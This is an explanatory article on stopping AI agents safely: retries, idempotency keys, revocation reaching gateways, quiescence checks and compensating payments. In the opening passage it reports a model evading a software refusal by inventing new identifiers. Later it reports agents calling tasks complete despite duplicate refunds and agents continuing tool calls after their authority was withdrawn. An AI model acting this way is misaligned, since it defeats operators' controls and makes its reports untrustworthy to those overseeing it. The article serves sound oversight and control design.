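Asking the model to give each operation an identifier may not reduce harm. In a pilot with 17 interrupted tasks and one small model, Trofimov and Novikov found no detectable reduction in harm from doing so. In one version of the test, the software refused three attempts to repeat completed work, and the model got around each refusal by inventing a new identifier. The pilot can't show how often stronger models would do this.

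Software can instead compute the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the action, its contents and a time slot. An unchanged retry in the same slot gets the same key, but the key changes if the agent changes the amount from $1,000 to $999 or retries after the slot has ended.

Trofimov and Novikov checked how keys computed only from a request's contents would have performed on recorded shopping tasks. The keys would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on which details the software compared. They would also have matched required writes in 30 episodes, 23 of which involved no harm. A company that suppresses all matching requests would therefore block some legitimate work.

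It seems safer for the company to give the intended effect a name before the model makes its first call. Khan uses names such as "refund" followed by the order number, which stay the same when a framework repeats a step. The harness should send this name as the key, replacing any key that the model supplies. If the agent then tries to split the $1,000 refund into two of $500, Stripe will return an error because the amount no longer matches the original request. A shop that owes two refunds on one order has to number them in their names.

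However, an idempotency key can't prevent a duplicate if the agent switches to another service. If the agent issues store credit through another company, the shop has to link the credit to the refund in its own records and count both against the same allowance.

### Four recovery policies on the same refund

Marla and Bhatnagar's *Permission to Retry* compares four policies for resuming an interrupted refund. It uses 14 schedules of events such as a lost acknowledgement, a withdrawn permission or an expired key. Each schedule ran with every combination of the four policies and the three service contracts, on both LangGraph and Temporal, giving 336 histories. A checker compared each result with the simulated provider's ledger, which the recovering software couldn't see.

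The results were identical on the two platforms. These are the figures for each one:

| Policy | What it does after an interruption | Histories passed | Completed correctly | Correctly refused | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry | Resends under the old permission with a new key | 30 of 42 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Revalidation | Checks the current permission, then resends with a new key | 36 of 42 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
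| Stable key | Resends with the original key | 31 of 42 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Reconciliation | Looks for the earlier result and never resends | 42 of 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Revalidation failed six times because it allowed a refund that was permitted but had already happened or was about to happen. The stable-key policy broke the permission rule in six histories and issued too many refunds in nine, and some histories had both failures. Checking permission and suppressing duplicates each prevented failures that the other allowed.

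Reconciliation completed only half of the refunds. It still received a perfect score because leaving an outcome unknown counted as a pass if the software kept the reservation. Three of the six unknown outcomes involved a provider that offered neither lookups nor duplicate suppression. In the other three, the request was still pending when the software checked.

Both the type of provider and the timing of the interruption mattered. If the software had saved the acknowledgement before it crashed, it could close the record even when the provider offered no lookup. An agent's harness should therefore save each acknowledgement to durable storage before doing anything else with it.

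The comparison has a narrow basis. The policies, the simulated provider and the checker all came from one project, so a mistaken assumption could affect all three. The tests covered one type of refund and used scripted decisions, without a language model or a real payment company. The agreement between LangGraph and Temporal is unsurprising because both ran the same application code. The counts do not estimate how often a policy would fail in practice, because Marla and Bhatnagar chose the schedules.

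The choice of schedules may also favour reconciliation. None of the schedules described includes a request that leaves the shop and then fails without taking effect. A policy that never resends does worst in that case, because the customer goes without the money until somebody authorises another attempt.

Xu's separate tests support the case for reconciliation but also show drawbacks. The full system, which also kept durable records and sealed its evidence, handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. When Xu made evidence storage fail, the full system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it marks actions complete only with proof.

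### What models choose after a timeout

A company might let the model decide whether to retry. Li tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs, instructing them to perform every action exactly once. The table shows how often they duplicated an effect. It omits GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the main test.

| What went wrong | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
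| The effect happened but the acknowledgement was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The effect happened but the service returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying it. This worked only when the effect was already visible. GPT-6 Astra did best with requests still in flight, but it duplicated 25% of them.

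An unreliable lookup could be worse than none. The stronger models duplicated 28% of writes when they could look them up immediately and 31% when the lookup was delayed, but only 13% when there was no lookup. They tended to trust a lookup that returned nothing, whereas without a lookup they asked a human operator in 87% of cases.

Giving every write an idempotency key cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and the agents used the keys in 98% of runs without further help. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

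*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit when most services ignored the keys. In trials where the acknowledgement was lost, blind retries created duplicates 53% of the time, and retries with keys 45%. Only three of the twelve workflows had a service that honoured keys, and those three produced no duplicates. The two models tested were small, with three and eight billion parameters, but a better model couldn't have made the other services recognise a key.

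RetryBench looks more closely at the single decision of whether to retry. The models had to start an automated build, open an issue, publish a software release or post a review comment, and the call timed out. Liu, Liu and Lu scored each choice in all three situations that could produce a "not found" result, so a model that retried without good evidence got no credit for happening to be right. They collected 1,728 decisions across the two main studies.

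In the wording study, the prompt stated that the original key would prevent a duplicate, so a retry with that key was the right choice. Some prompts also displayed a second, invalid key under different descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna depended on the description:

| Description of the invalid key | Luna reused the original key | Luna used the invalid key | Luna left the task unresolved |
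|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

Three new phrasings of each description gave a similar difference. Luna reused the original key in 113 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the other key a neutral key string, and in 27 of 120 when the prompt called it a recovery key.

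The other study offered no key and at most described the evidence as "weak". GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 still retried in 648 of 768 decisions, though they did so 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu, Liu and Lu don't count these retries as violations, because the prompt didn't explain that a lookup could be out of date.

In RetryBench's main studies, all the models ran with reasoning switched off, on four invented tasks, and the strong wording effect appeared in only one of those tasks. Even so, the order in which options are listed shouldn't influence whether a company pays a customer twice. The harness can check the grant, the key and the evidence with ordinary code, and ask the model only about cases that the rules leave open.

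These experiments deliberately caused the failures, whereas Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which agents' own code had failed partway through. An estimated 24.6% of recoveries after a confirmed partial execution did harm that remained at the end. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample duplicated an effect, and the rest deleted something or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the confirmed cases came from one simulated shopping application, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

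People can't rely on the agent's own report to find duplicates. In Li's main test, the agent reported the task as completed at the end of 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Keeping the right to look

Withdrawing permission to write should not also remove permission to look up outcomes. If one credential covers both and the operator revokes it, the shop can no longer use it to check on the refund. In *Permission to Retry*, reconciliation could still look up refunds after authority was withdrawn. Revalidation had no lookup and could no longer send refunds, so it left the outcomes of six refunds unknown.

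*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds the same separation into a runtime for agents. After a crash, the runtime may query a provider for the receipt of an earlier request, if the provider supports this, but may not blindly repeat the request. Records of past actions can be used to explain what happened but never count as permission to act.

Read access can also do harm, because an attacker who controls the refund agent could use it to collect customers' details. The remaining permission should therefore cover only the status of requests already sent and end once the shop has closed those records. A separate program or a person can hold it, so that the suspect agent loses all access.

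Existing services make this practical. Stripe lets a business create restricted keys with only the necessary permissions, and it can notify the business of new events. The shop can put its own reference on each refund when creating it, then match the notice to its records without involving the agent.

### Holding the reservation, and what it costs

While the outcome is unknown, the shop should keep the $1,000 reserved, because releasing it early could let a second refund through. A single-use approval should likewise stay unavailable. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks an approval as used before sending the request and doesn't make it available again after a crash.

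Holding a reservation has a cost, which *Permission to Retry* doesn't measure because each history involved only one refund. On average,

money held = unknown outcomes per hour × average amount × hours until resolved

Suppose a shop issues 100 refunds of $1,000 each an hour and loses track of whether 1% of them went through. If each unknown outcome takes a day to resolve, the shop has $24,000 in reserve at any time. If a lookup resolves each one in five minutes, it has about $83 in reserve. Faster reconciliation therefore frees far more money than releasing individual reservations early, and it doesn't risk paying twice.

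If the first request never ran, the customer goes without the money while the shop waits for evidence. The wait could last indefinitely if the provider offers no lookup, so the shop needs a deadline at which a person takes over the case.

The software shouldn't release the money automatically at that deadline, because this would treat the lack of a reply as proof that the payment failed. With Li's varying delays, even an hour's wait covered only 82% of cases. An authorized person can contact the provider, or decide that the shop will risk a second payment and charge it to a separate budget. A company might reasonably accept in advance the risk of sending a duplicate appointment reminder, but it should usually keep checking whether a $1,000 refund went through.

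The shop's next step then depends on what it learns and on whether the grant is still in force:

| What the shop learns | If the grant is in force | If the grant is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| The refund has committed | Record the $1,000 as spent | Record the $1,000 as spent |
| The request is still running | Keep the reservation and look again | Keep the reservation and look again |
| "Not found", and the original key still works | Retry with the same key and the same details | Keep the reservation and look again |
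| "Not found", and no working key | Keep the reservation and look again | Keep the reservation and look again |
| Proof that the request ended without an effect | A new attempt is allowed | Release the reservation; a refund needs a new grant |

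## Checking that no further effect can arrive

A lookup can settle what happened to one refund. The operator may still have to tell a manager or a regulator that the agent has stopped. That is a claim about the future, and people use it to mean three different things:

- No new use: no further request can get permission under the grant.
- No late effect: no request that already has permission can still cause a forbidden effect.
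- No running work: nothing that began under the grant is still active.

In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro separates these claims because only one implies another. If no work is running, no late effect can arrive. But an agent that is idle between jobs may still hold a valid grant, and a request may keep running harmlessly if the provider will carry it out only in the approved form. A system can also refuse every new request while an old one is about to commit.

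Santos-Grueiro treats a grant as ended once no new use and no late effect are possible. This seems the right check for most operators, because requiring all running work to stop would also end harmless jobs.

As with the refund that committed at 12:00:03, whether an effect is forbidden depends on which moment the operator's rule uses.

### A Kafka write after every server had applied the withdrawal

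Companies use Kafka to record streams of messages, such as orders or payments, on a group of servers called brokers. A program needs permission to write to a stream. An administrator can delete that permission, but it is hard to know when the last write under it has happened.

Kafka can report a deletion as complete before every broker has applied it. In all ten trials, a broker that lagged behind accepted a request and wrote its message. Waiting until every broker has applied the deletion makes new requests fail, but it doesn't stop a request that has already passed the permission check, because a broker checks permission before it writes. Santos-Grueiro at first modelled the problem as if waiting were enough. When Santos-Grueiro paused a request between the check and the write, waited for every broker to apply the deletion and then released the request, it still wrote its message.

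The model represented the brokers' permissions correctly but did not include the write that followed. An operator who hears that every gateway now refuses the agent can make the same mistake by concluding that nothing more can happen.

In the repaired version, each request records which version of the permission it passed under and keeps a marker open until it finishes writing. A withdrawal closes that version, so no request can open a new marker under it. The system then waits for the existing markers to close before confirming the withdrawal. In ten trials, no forbidden write followed the confirmation, and all ten legitimate writes went through. When Santos-Grueiro blocked new use without waiting, or waited without blocking new use, old requests could still write in all eight runs of each variant.

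In all ten trials without the repair, a broker that rejoined the group after a restart let a forbidden write through. When a broker restarts, its confirmation therefore stops counting until the broker has reloaded the current permissions.

### Empty queues in NATS and old requests in Kubernetes

NATS passes messages between programs, and an administrator can purge a queue to drop waiting work. In 30 trials, Santos-Grueiro purged a queue after NATS had handed one message to a worker program. The counters then showed no messages stored, awaiting delivery or awaiting acknowledgement, but the worker still published its result in every trial.

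The NATS maintainers replied that they intended this separation, which is fair because the counters measure only the queue, not the programs it feeds. But the shop's own job queue could look just as empty at 12:00:11, because a worker had taken the retry a second earlier.

Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, has a similar gap inside a single server. Santos-Grueiro paused a request to store a configuration record after the access rules had allowed it, then deleted the only rule permitting it. A new request failed, but the paused one stored its record in all 30 trials.

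### A merge that GitHub's agent tool could not tie to the review

An approved request can also have an effect that nobody approved, even if the approval is never withdrawn. On GitHub, where developers keep and review code, a person might approve one version of a proposed change and ask an agent to merge it into the main code. If somebody edits the change before the merge, the agent should not merge the new version, because nobody has reviewed it.

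A caller using GitHub's ordinary API can name the reviewed version, and GitHub then refuses the merge if the latest version is different. In 25 paired tests, it refused every changed version and merged every unchanged one. The merge tool in GitHub's official server for AI agents lacked this option in the revision that Santos-Grueiro tested, and one complete run through that server merged the newer, unreviewed version.

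Somebody can always change the code after the agent's last check, so checking again before merging doesn't solve the problem. The agent could refuse to merge, but that would also block properly approved changes. Santos-Grueiro proves that no program limited to this tool's controls can both complete every approved merge and avoid every unapproved one.

Agent tools may often omit or change such controls. Santos-Grueiro traced one control in each of 20 operations from the provider's interface, through a software library, to an agent tool. The libraries kept all 20 controls, but the tools kept 11, omitted two, weakened two and moved five to a different decision point. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to check the tool itself as well as the provider's documentation.

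Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that any of these systems violates its documented guarantees. The cases illustrate different mechanisms but don't show how often late effects happen in practice.

### Binding, rechecking and waiting

Each of these problems can be fixed at the commit point. *Binding* ties a request to the exact thing somebody approved. *Rechecking* repeats the permission check after the last relevant change. *Waiting* delays confirmation of a withdrawal until earlier requests have finished.

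| Repair | Where it helps | Forbidden effects before | Forbidden effects after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | A GitHub merge whose target may change | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | The tool has to offer the option |
| Bind | A NATS message that may arrive twice | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Works only while NATS remembers the identifier |
| Recheck | A Kubernetes request whose permission may disappear | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Leaves a short gap between the check and the write |
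| Wait | A NATS message already with a worker | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Somebody has to track the worker |
| Wait | A Kafka write already past its check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Slows writing and delays confirmation |

The time limit on NATS's memory is easy to exceed. When the limit was half a second, a retry after 0.8 seconds produced a second effect.

Santos-Grueiro measured the cost of waiting in a small Kafka installation with three brokers. The figures are medians against unmodified Kafka:

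| Version | Writing speed, 32 simultaneous senders | Writing speed, 128 simultaneous senders |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for earlier requests | 4.2% lower | 11.8% lower |
| Also collects proof from every broker | 18.9% lower | 15.0% lower |

Individual runs of the full version at the higher load ranged from 42% slower to 23% faster, so these figures are only a rough guide. Confirmation usually came 18.6 milliseconds after the deletion if the brokers' evidence was current, but took about five seconds after a fresh start.

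A stuck request is a bigger problem than the average delay. In 120 trials with a stalled request, the system correctly withheld confirmation until the request ended, while unrelated work continued. That wait could last any length of time. A cruder version was equally safe, but it held up everything on the broker, including unrelated writes, until the old request finished.

The shop can copy parts of this. It can attach an idempotency key to each refund and recheck the grant at its own gate. It can also wait to report the agent as "stopped" until it knows the outcome of every request already sent.

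### Six stages between a withdrawal and its result

An agent may reach its tools through many gateways, each with its own stored copy of the agent's permissions. A withdrawal then has to travel from the system that issued the grant to every gateway, and somebody has to decide at which point it is complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the journey into six stages:

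| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The sending system has stored a notice to send |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified the notice and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the grant and has returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has come through any gateway during a stated observation period |

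A withdrawal counts as complete under this rule:

complete = C0 AND, for every gateway *g*, C4(*g*) AND C5(*g*)

The rule leaves out C1 to C3 because they show only that the notice is making progress. Liu and colleagues prove that evidence ending at C3 can't show whether the withdrawal is complete. Two cases can have identical records up to that stage. In one, every gateway receives the notice and refuses the agent's calls. In the other, the notice gets stuck between the receiving system and one gateway, which lets a call through. A checker that sees only the shared records must answer "complete" in both cases or "incomplete" in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

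### 112 late effects after an acknowledged notice

Liu and colleagues created the second case on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent withdrawal notices to two receiving systems, each of which passed the notices on to four gateways. After each withdrawal, a test program tried 225 calls that would create a file or add a database row. The researchers checked the files and the database directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

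A firewall rule then blocked only the path from one receiving system to its four gateways. That system still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the withdrawal looked successful up to C3. However, all 112 calls assigned to its gateways took effect, while the other gateways refused the remaining 113.

| Condition | Effects in each round of 225 calls | Effects in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice reached every gateway | 0 | 0 |
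| Notice stuck after C3 | 112 | 3,360 |
| Path restored | 0 | 0 |

A second set of 16 machines gave exactly the same totals, which is unsurprising because the researchers had decided in advance which calls would go through which gateway. For the same reason, the share of about 50% doesn't measure how often such failures happen. The experiment does show that half the gateways can still accept the old grant after the sender has received every acknowledgement.

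The sender may not try again. Keycloak can push notices to a receiver or let the receiver collect them, and both methods worked when the rest of the path worked. But once a receiver had acknowledged a pushed notice, Keycloak no longer held it for collection. The sender should therefore decide whether to resend by checking for missing receipts from the gateways, not for a missing acknowledgement from the receiver.

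Extra delivery paths reduce late calls but require more messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways with a fifth of the direct notices suppressed. Gateways that could also get notices from one another let through an average of 0.9 late calls each, compared with 50.5 for gateways that only read a shared log from time to time. Sharing notices took eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half the notices suppressed, it took 9.5, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

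### What live agents did after the withdrawal

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, but an agent may respond to a refusal by changing its plan or giving up. Liu and colleagues therefore gave ten file and database tasks to an existing test agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. They ran each task twice under each condition and withdrew the agent's authority just after its first tool call.

| | Notice reached the gateways | Notice stuck after C3 |
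|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

Many of the 344 calls changed nothing, and two of the runs that continued had no further effect. Agents that met refusals made far fewer calls, so the two columns don't cover the same sequence of actions. Only 4 of the 60 runs across all conditions passed the benchmark's own test, so a more capable agent might have done more with its leftover authority.

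In three of the runs where the notice arrived, the agent stopped after its first call. Those runs produced no late effects, but they didn't test whether the gateways would have refused one. Likewise, an operator who sees no refunds for an hour should check whether anything tried to issue one.

Liu and colleagues also applied weaker rules to eight constructed cases, only one of which was a complete withdrawal. A rule that accepted C3 as completion wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that accepted receipts from every gateway wrongly passed five, including three in which the records already showed a violation. The full rule gave the right result in all eight cases, though its designers also wrote the cases.

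Even the full rule doesn't prove that no late effect will occur. C4 means that the gateways refuse new requests, which wasn't enough in Kafka, and C5 covers only the chosen observation period. If a request passed its check before the withdrawal and then stalled for an hour, a ten-minute observation period would miss it. Watching for longer rules out a late effect only if the operator knows how long a request can remain pending.

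### The quiescence certificate

Zhu and Wang propose a certificate that requires the operator to account for every piece of work that the withdrawn grant could still support, wherever that work is. It doesn't depend on watching for long enough. They call the result *quiescence*, but it covers only the withdrawn grant, so an agent can go on working under another. The certificate corresponds to no new use together with no late effect.

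Every system on the list that the operator fixed when recording the withdrawal must sign a report with the following contents:

| Part of the report | Example from the refund case |
|---|---|
| The withdrawal and the list it refers to | Epoch 7 and the shop's list of systems |
| When the fence took effect, and the last log entry that the report covers | A gate that the shop installed at 12:00:07 |
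| Work still open under the old grant | The retry that is due at 12:00:10 |
| Effects accepted before the fence, each with its own receipt | The refund that committed at 12:00:03 |
| Messages sent to other systems or received from them | The request that left at 12:00:00 |
| Anything the system could not determine | A provider that does not answer |

A system may start the scan for its report only once its fence is in place, because otherwise the scan could miss work that arrives after it starts. The report also covers nothing later than the log entry it names, so nobody can sign a clean report and fill in the missing receipts afterwards.

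### Matching messages one by one

A job can still be pending even when every system reports that it has none. Suppose the shop sends collection jobs to a courier company. The courier's system reports that it has no jobs. The shop's system then reports that it has none left to send, because its last job is on the network between them. Both reports are true, but the courier receives that job a minute later.

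Zhu and Wang close this gap by giving every message a unique identifier. The withdrawal freezes the list of messages that systems had already sent under the old grant, and each message on it needs exactly one of three endings. The receiving system accepted it into a job that its own report covers, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that a system enforces. In symbols, the identifiers have to satisfy

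sent = frozen list = ended

The check must match message identifiers, because the totals can agree even when a message is missing. If the shop sent messages 17 and 18 and the courier's records contain message 18 twice, each side counts two messages although message 17 is still missing.

The operator is still responsible for a message after it has been accepted, because the work has only moved to a new job. That job has to finish, be blocked by a fence or continue under a different grant before the certificate can be issued.

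### Why the verdict needs a third value

The checker combines the reports into one of three verdicts, and the order of its rules matters:

1. If reliable evidence shows a live job, an unmatched message or an effect that got past a fence, the verdict is *not quiescent*.
2. Otherwise, if a report is missing, out of date or in conflict with another, the verdict is *indeterminate*.
3. Otherwise, the verdict is *quiescent*.

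A checker with only two values would have to treat a missing report either as success, which is dangerous, or as proof of a live job, which is safer but could send people looking for work that doesn't exist. The right response also differs, because a known job needs a fence, while a missing report needs a working connection or a call to the provider.

An indeterminate verdict doesn't become positive just because time passes, so a permanent outage at one listed system can permanently prevent a certificate. The verdict also stays indeterminate if a system signs two different accounts of the same fact, because the later account doesn't replace the earlier one. In either case, the company can still contain the risk, for example by keeping the money reserved, but it shouldn't record the agent as stopped.

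In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, 11 of 17 scenarios ended in a verdict: six quiescent, three not quiescent and two indeterminate. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered and resealed so that their checksums still matched. The tests show that software can apply the rules consistently, but not that real providers would supply the reports. A valid signature also proves only who made a report, not that it is true.

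### What an opaque service makes impossible

Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can certify that a service will produce no further effects if it offers no list of unfinished work, no fence, no enforced deadline and no way to observe its effects independently. Suppose that in one situation the service has finished everything, and in another it holds a delayed job that will issue a refund tomorrow. Today, the two look the same from outside. A checker that declares the agent stopped is wrong in the second situation, and one that never does so fails to recognise that the agent has stopped in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the odds of declaring the agent stopped would be the same in both.

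The service can remove the obstacle by offering any one of three reliable controls. A fence would refuse the delayed job, a final status would show whether the job exists, and an enforced deadline would prevent the job from running after a set time. The expiry time on the agent's grant is a fallback only if the service checks it before committing. A company should ask about these controls before it lets an agent use the service, because it will be too late to add them in an emergency.

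Santos-Grueiro's checking software returns "unsupported" when it lacks evidence for a conclusion. Seven of the eight operations audited got this verdict because the evidence did not establish how the operation led to its effect, how the work was linked to its permission, or what a "success" reply meant. The sample wasn't representative, but operators will probably get many indeterminate verdicts when they first try to certify a real system.

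### A checklist for the refund

Suppose that at 12:00:07 the operator installs a gate where requests leave the shop. At 12:05:00, a lookup finds a committed refund with the shop's own reference. The operator needs to check that no further refund can commit under the withdrawn grant.

| Check | 12:00:05 | 12:00:15 | 12:05:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the issuer stopped creating authority under the grant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
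| Does every listed route have a fence? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can any known job still act? | Yes, the retry | No, the gate refused it | No |
| Does every request sent before the fence have a final outcome? | No | No | Yes, it committed at 12:00:03 |
| Would the provider ignore a second copy of the first request? | Yes, while it keeps the key | Yes, while it keeps the key | Yes, while it keeps the key |
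| Verdict | Not stopped | Indeterminate | Stopped |

At 12:00:05, the waiting retry could still cause another refund, so the verdict is not indeterminate even though the outcome of the first request is unknown. At 12:00:15 the retry is gone, and the verdict is indeterminate because that outcome is still unknown. If the lookup at 12:05:00 had returned "not found", the verdict would have remained indeterminate unless the provider could also rule out a late refund.

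Passing every check shows only that no further effect can arrive through the routes on the operator's list. If the list omits the store-credit service, for example, every check can pass while the agent still issues credit there. The operator should therefore compare the list with the agent's actual tools, credentials and network connections, and do so again whenever somebody adds a tool or changes a gateway.

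The verdict doesn't undo past effects either. The customer still has the $1,000, and recovering it would take a separately authorised charge.

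## Why compensation is authorised separately from withdrawal

At 12:05:00 the refund agent has stopped, but the customer has $1,000 that the shop's operator tried to avoid paying. To withdraw the agent's grant, the operator only had to know which grant to end, but charging the customer's card to get the money back requires much more.

| | Withdrawing the grant | Charging the customer $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
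| What the operator has to know | Which grant to end | Which customer to charge, how much, and whether the refund went through |
| Doing it twice | Same result as doing it once | The customer pays $2,000 |
| Acting on a false alarm | A legitimate refund has to wait | The customer loses $1,000 |
| No reply arrives | Send the command again | Find out what happened before trying again |

Withdrawal only removes a permission. A charge is a new external effect, so someone needs permission to make it, even if it would offset the refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees.

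### Stopping an agent on suspicion

An operator often has to stop an agent before knowing what is wrong with it. Syed and colleagues allow for this in their design for cryptocurrency withdrawals, where an alert about odd behaviour can pause a program or send its requests for review but can never authorise a payment.

Suppose a shop's monitoring system raises ten alarms a month about $1,000 refunds, and two are right. If each alarm withdraws a grant of authority, eight honest customers wait for their money. If each alarm also charges the customer's card, the shop takes $8,000 from them. Alarms of this quality are good enough to pause refunds but not to charge cards.

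Withdrawal can still harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor stops the transaction. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or handed over the documents to save the money.

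Withdrawing an agent's authority may also have contractual consequences. Blycha and colleagues suggest that parties could agree that revoking it under one contract triggers a duty to notify others, or even a default, under another.

So withdrawal isn't always safe, but its harm comes from work left unfinished. Stopping the agent does not itself transfer any money. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to show the user the trade-off before it aborts, so that the user chooses which loss to accept. That would suit the flat, where a few hours' delay would probably do little harm, but not a case where someone is using a stolen credential to empty an account.

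### Repairs that make things worse

At 12:00:05 the shop could not have known whether an automatic charge would match a real refund, because it had no answer from the provider yet and the request could have been lost.

Reconciliation comes before repair because software can also compensate for an action that never took effect. Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer $80, the call times out without a payment being made, and the software automatically refunds $80. A card refund normally has to reference the original payment, so the provider would refuse this one. Store credit and bank transfers usually have no such link, so the customer would gain $80.

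A repair can also fail partway. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same checks to a compensating action as to any other external action. Its target must be approved and reversible, nothing that still depends on the target may be left behind, and the check must allow for a delayed effect. If the compensating call times out, the operator has a second unknown outcome to resolve. The shop could then be unsure about both the refund and the charge, and retrying the charge without checking whether the first attempt went through could leave the customer $1,000 worse off than before the agent acted.

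Undoing everything an agent did may destroy other people's work. The recovery program in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) works through the compensations for every completed action in its log, but one agent's log may not show what others have since done that depends on its actions. Suppose the complaints agent opened a replacement order before the operator withdrew its grant. The billing agent, working under its own grant, has since invoiced the order, and the warehouse has shipped it. Deleting the order would leave an invoice and a parcel with no matching order. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing workflows written by AI, rejects any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on one that is no longer valid.

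Reversing an action is sometimes more dangerous than the action itself. *Revoco*, an open-source tool for undoing agents' actions, gives the example of a deleted user account. If an administrator had deleted the account because an attacker controlled it, an automatic rollback would restore the attacker's access.

### New routes for misuse

A company should let many people and programs stop an agent, since a support clerk or a monitoring script may be the first to detect a problem, perhaps at night. Suppose a shop lets 30 employees and one script use its stop button. If the button also moves money, all 31 of them can now move money.

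If the stop procedure automatically refunds an agent's recent sales, a dishonest buyer can wait for the goods to arrive and then send the agent strange requests until an alarm triggers the stop. Employees may also hesitate to press a stop button that could charge hundreds of customers, which would delay stopping the agent.

Syed and colleagues warn that a pause function must not become an unrestricted way to transfer funds. They wrote after the October 2026 attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which unauthorised withdrawals totalled about $6.3 billion. Binance's preliminary account reported no evidence of stolen wallet keys. An attacker who takes over a service that is allowed to request payments doesn't need the keys, and an emergency stop that could move money would be another such service.

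Restoring the refund agent's old grant would also be a mistake, because that grant never covered charging the customer and any leftover copy of the refund request would become valid again. Ding and colleagues count reviving used-up authority among the most serious recovery failures, because the result is outside the agent's control. A new grant that has its own epoch number and covers only the repair avoids the problem.

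### A refund that leaves a credential working

Compensation doesn't guarantee withdrawal either. An agent may buy something that gives it new powers, such as an account, a rented computer or a key to a data service. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that refunding such a purchase returns the money without necessarily disabling what the agent bought.

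The design records three things separately for each purchase: the status of the payment, the status of the delivery, and whether the agent can use what it received. A purchased credential can therefore be delivered and refunded but still active. A single status field set to "refunded" would not show that the agent can still use it.

This matters most when a company limits its agent by budget. Suppose an agent has $20 and may rent one computer at a time, for $20. It rents a computer, gets a refund and keeps a working login. If the company's software treats the refund as a return of the computer, the agent can rent another. After *k* refunds and one purchase that it keeps, the agent has

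live logins = *k* + 1

and has spent $20 in total. Four refunds would give it five computers.

To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep counting the computer against the agent's limit until an authorised step ends its usefulness. The provider can confirm that it has destroyed the resource, or a permanent fence can refuse the login. The agent's statement that it has deleted the login doesn't count, and neither does refunding the money to the budget. They prove that a refund alone never frees capacity, but this follows from how they define a refund in their model. The proof gives designers a rule to implement, but it doesn't show how often real providers leave credentials working after a refund.

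An operator who reverses an agent's purchases should therefore check each one for credentials, accounts and helper agents, and withdraw those separately.

### A repaired violation is still a violation

Suppose the shop recovers the $1,000 by charging the customer's card. Its balance is back where it started, but the refund still happened.

Santos-Grueiro judges safety after every effect, not only at the end, so a later compensation can't erase a violation. If the operator's rule required a valid grant at the moment of commit, the refund at 12:00:03 broke it, and a compensating charge at 12:30 doesn't change that. Instead of reversing the refund, the operator may decide afterwards to accept it, which agency lawyers call ratification.

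The distinction is useful in practice because an incident report that lists only final balances would show nothing wrong, and nobody would ask why the provider never heard about the withdrawal. Bhatia and Neuman also worry about moral hazard, where people take more risks because somebody else bears the losses. If repairs become easy and automatic, developers may let agents guess more often instead of asking the user. They propose that every repair should permanently lower the reputation of the agent that made it necessary, even if the repair worked perfectly. The worry is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the effect in working systems.

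### The case for doing both at once

The best argument against separation is given in *Revoco*'s documentation, which says that "Revocation alone stops the bleeding and leaves the damage." *Revoco* has a single command, "contain", that revokes a grant and everything delegated from it, then rolls back every action taken under it. Rolling back without revoking would be worse than revoking alone, since an attacker could repeat the action.

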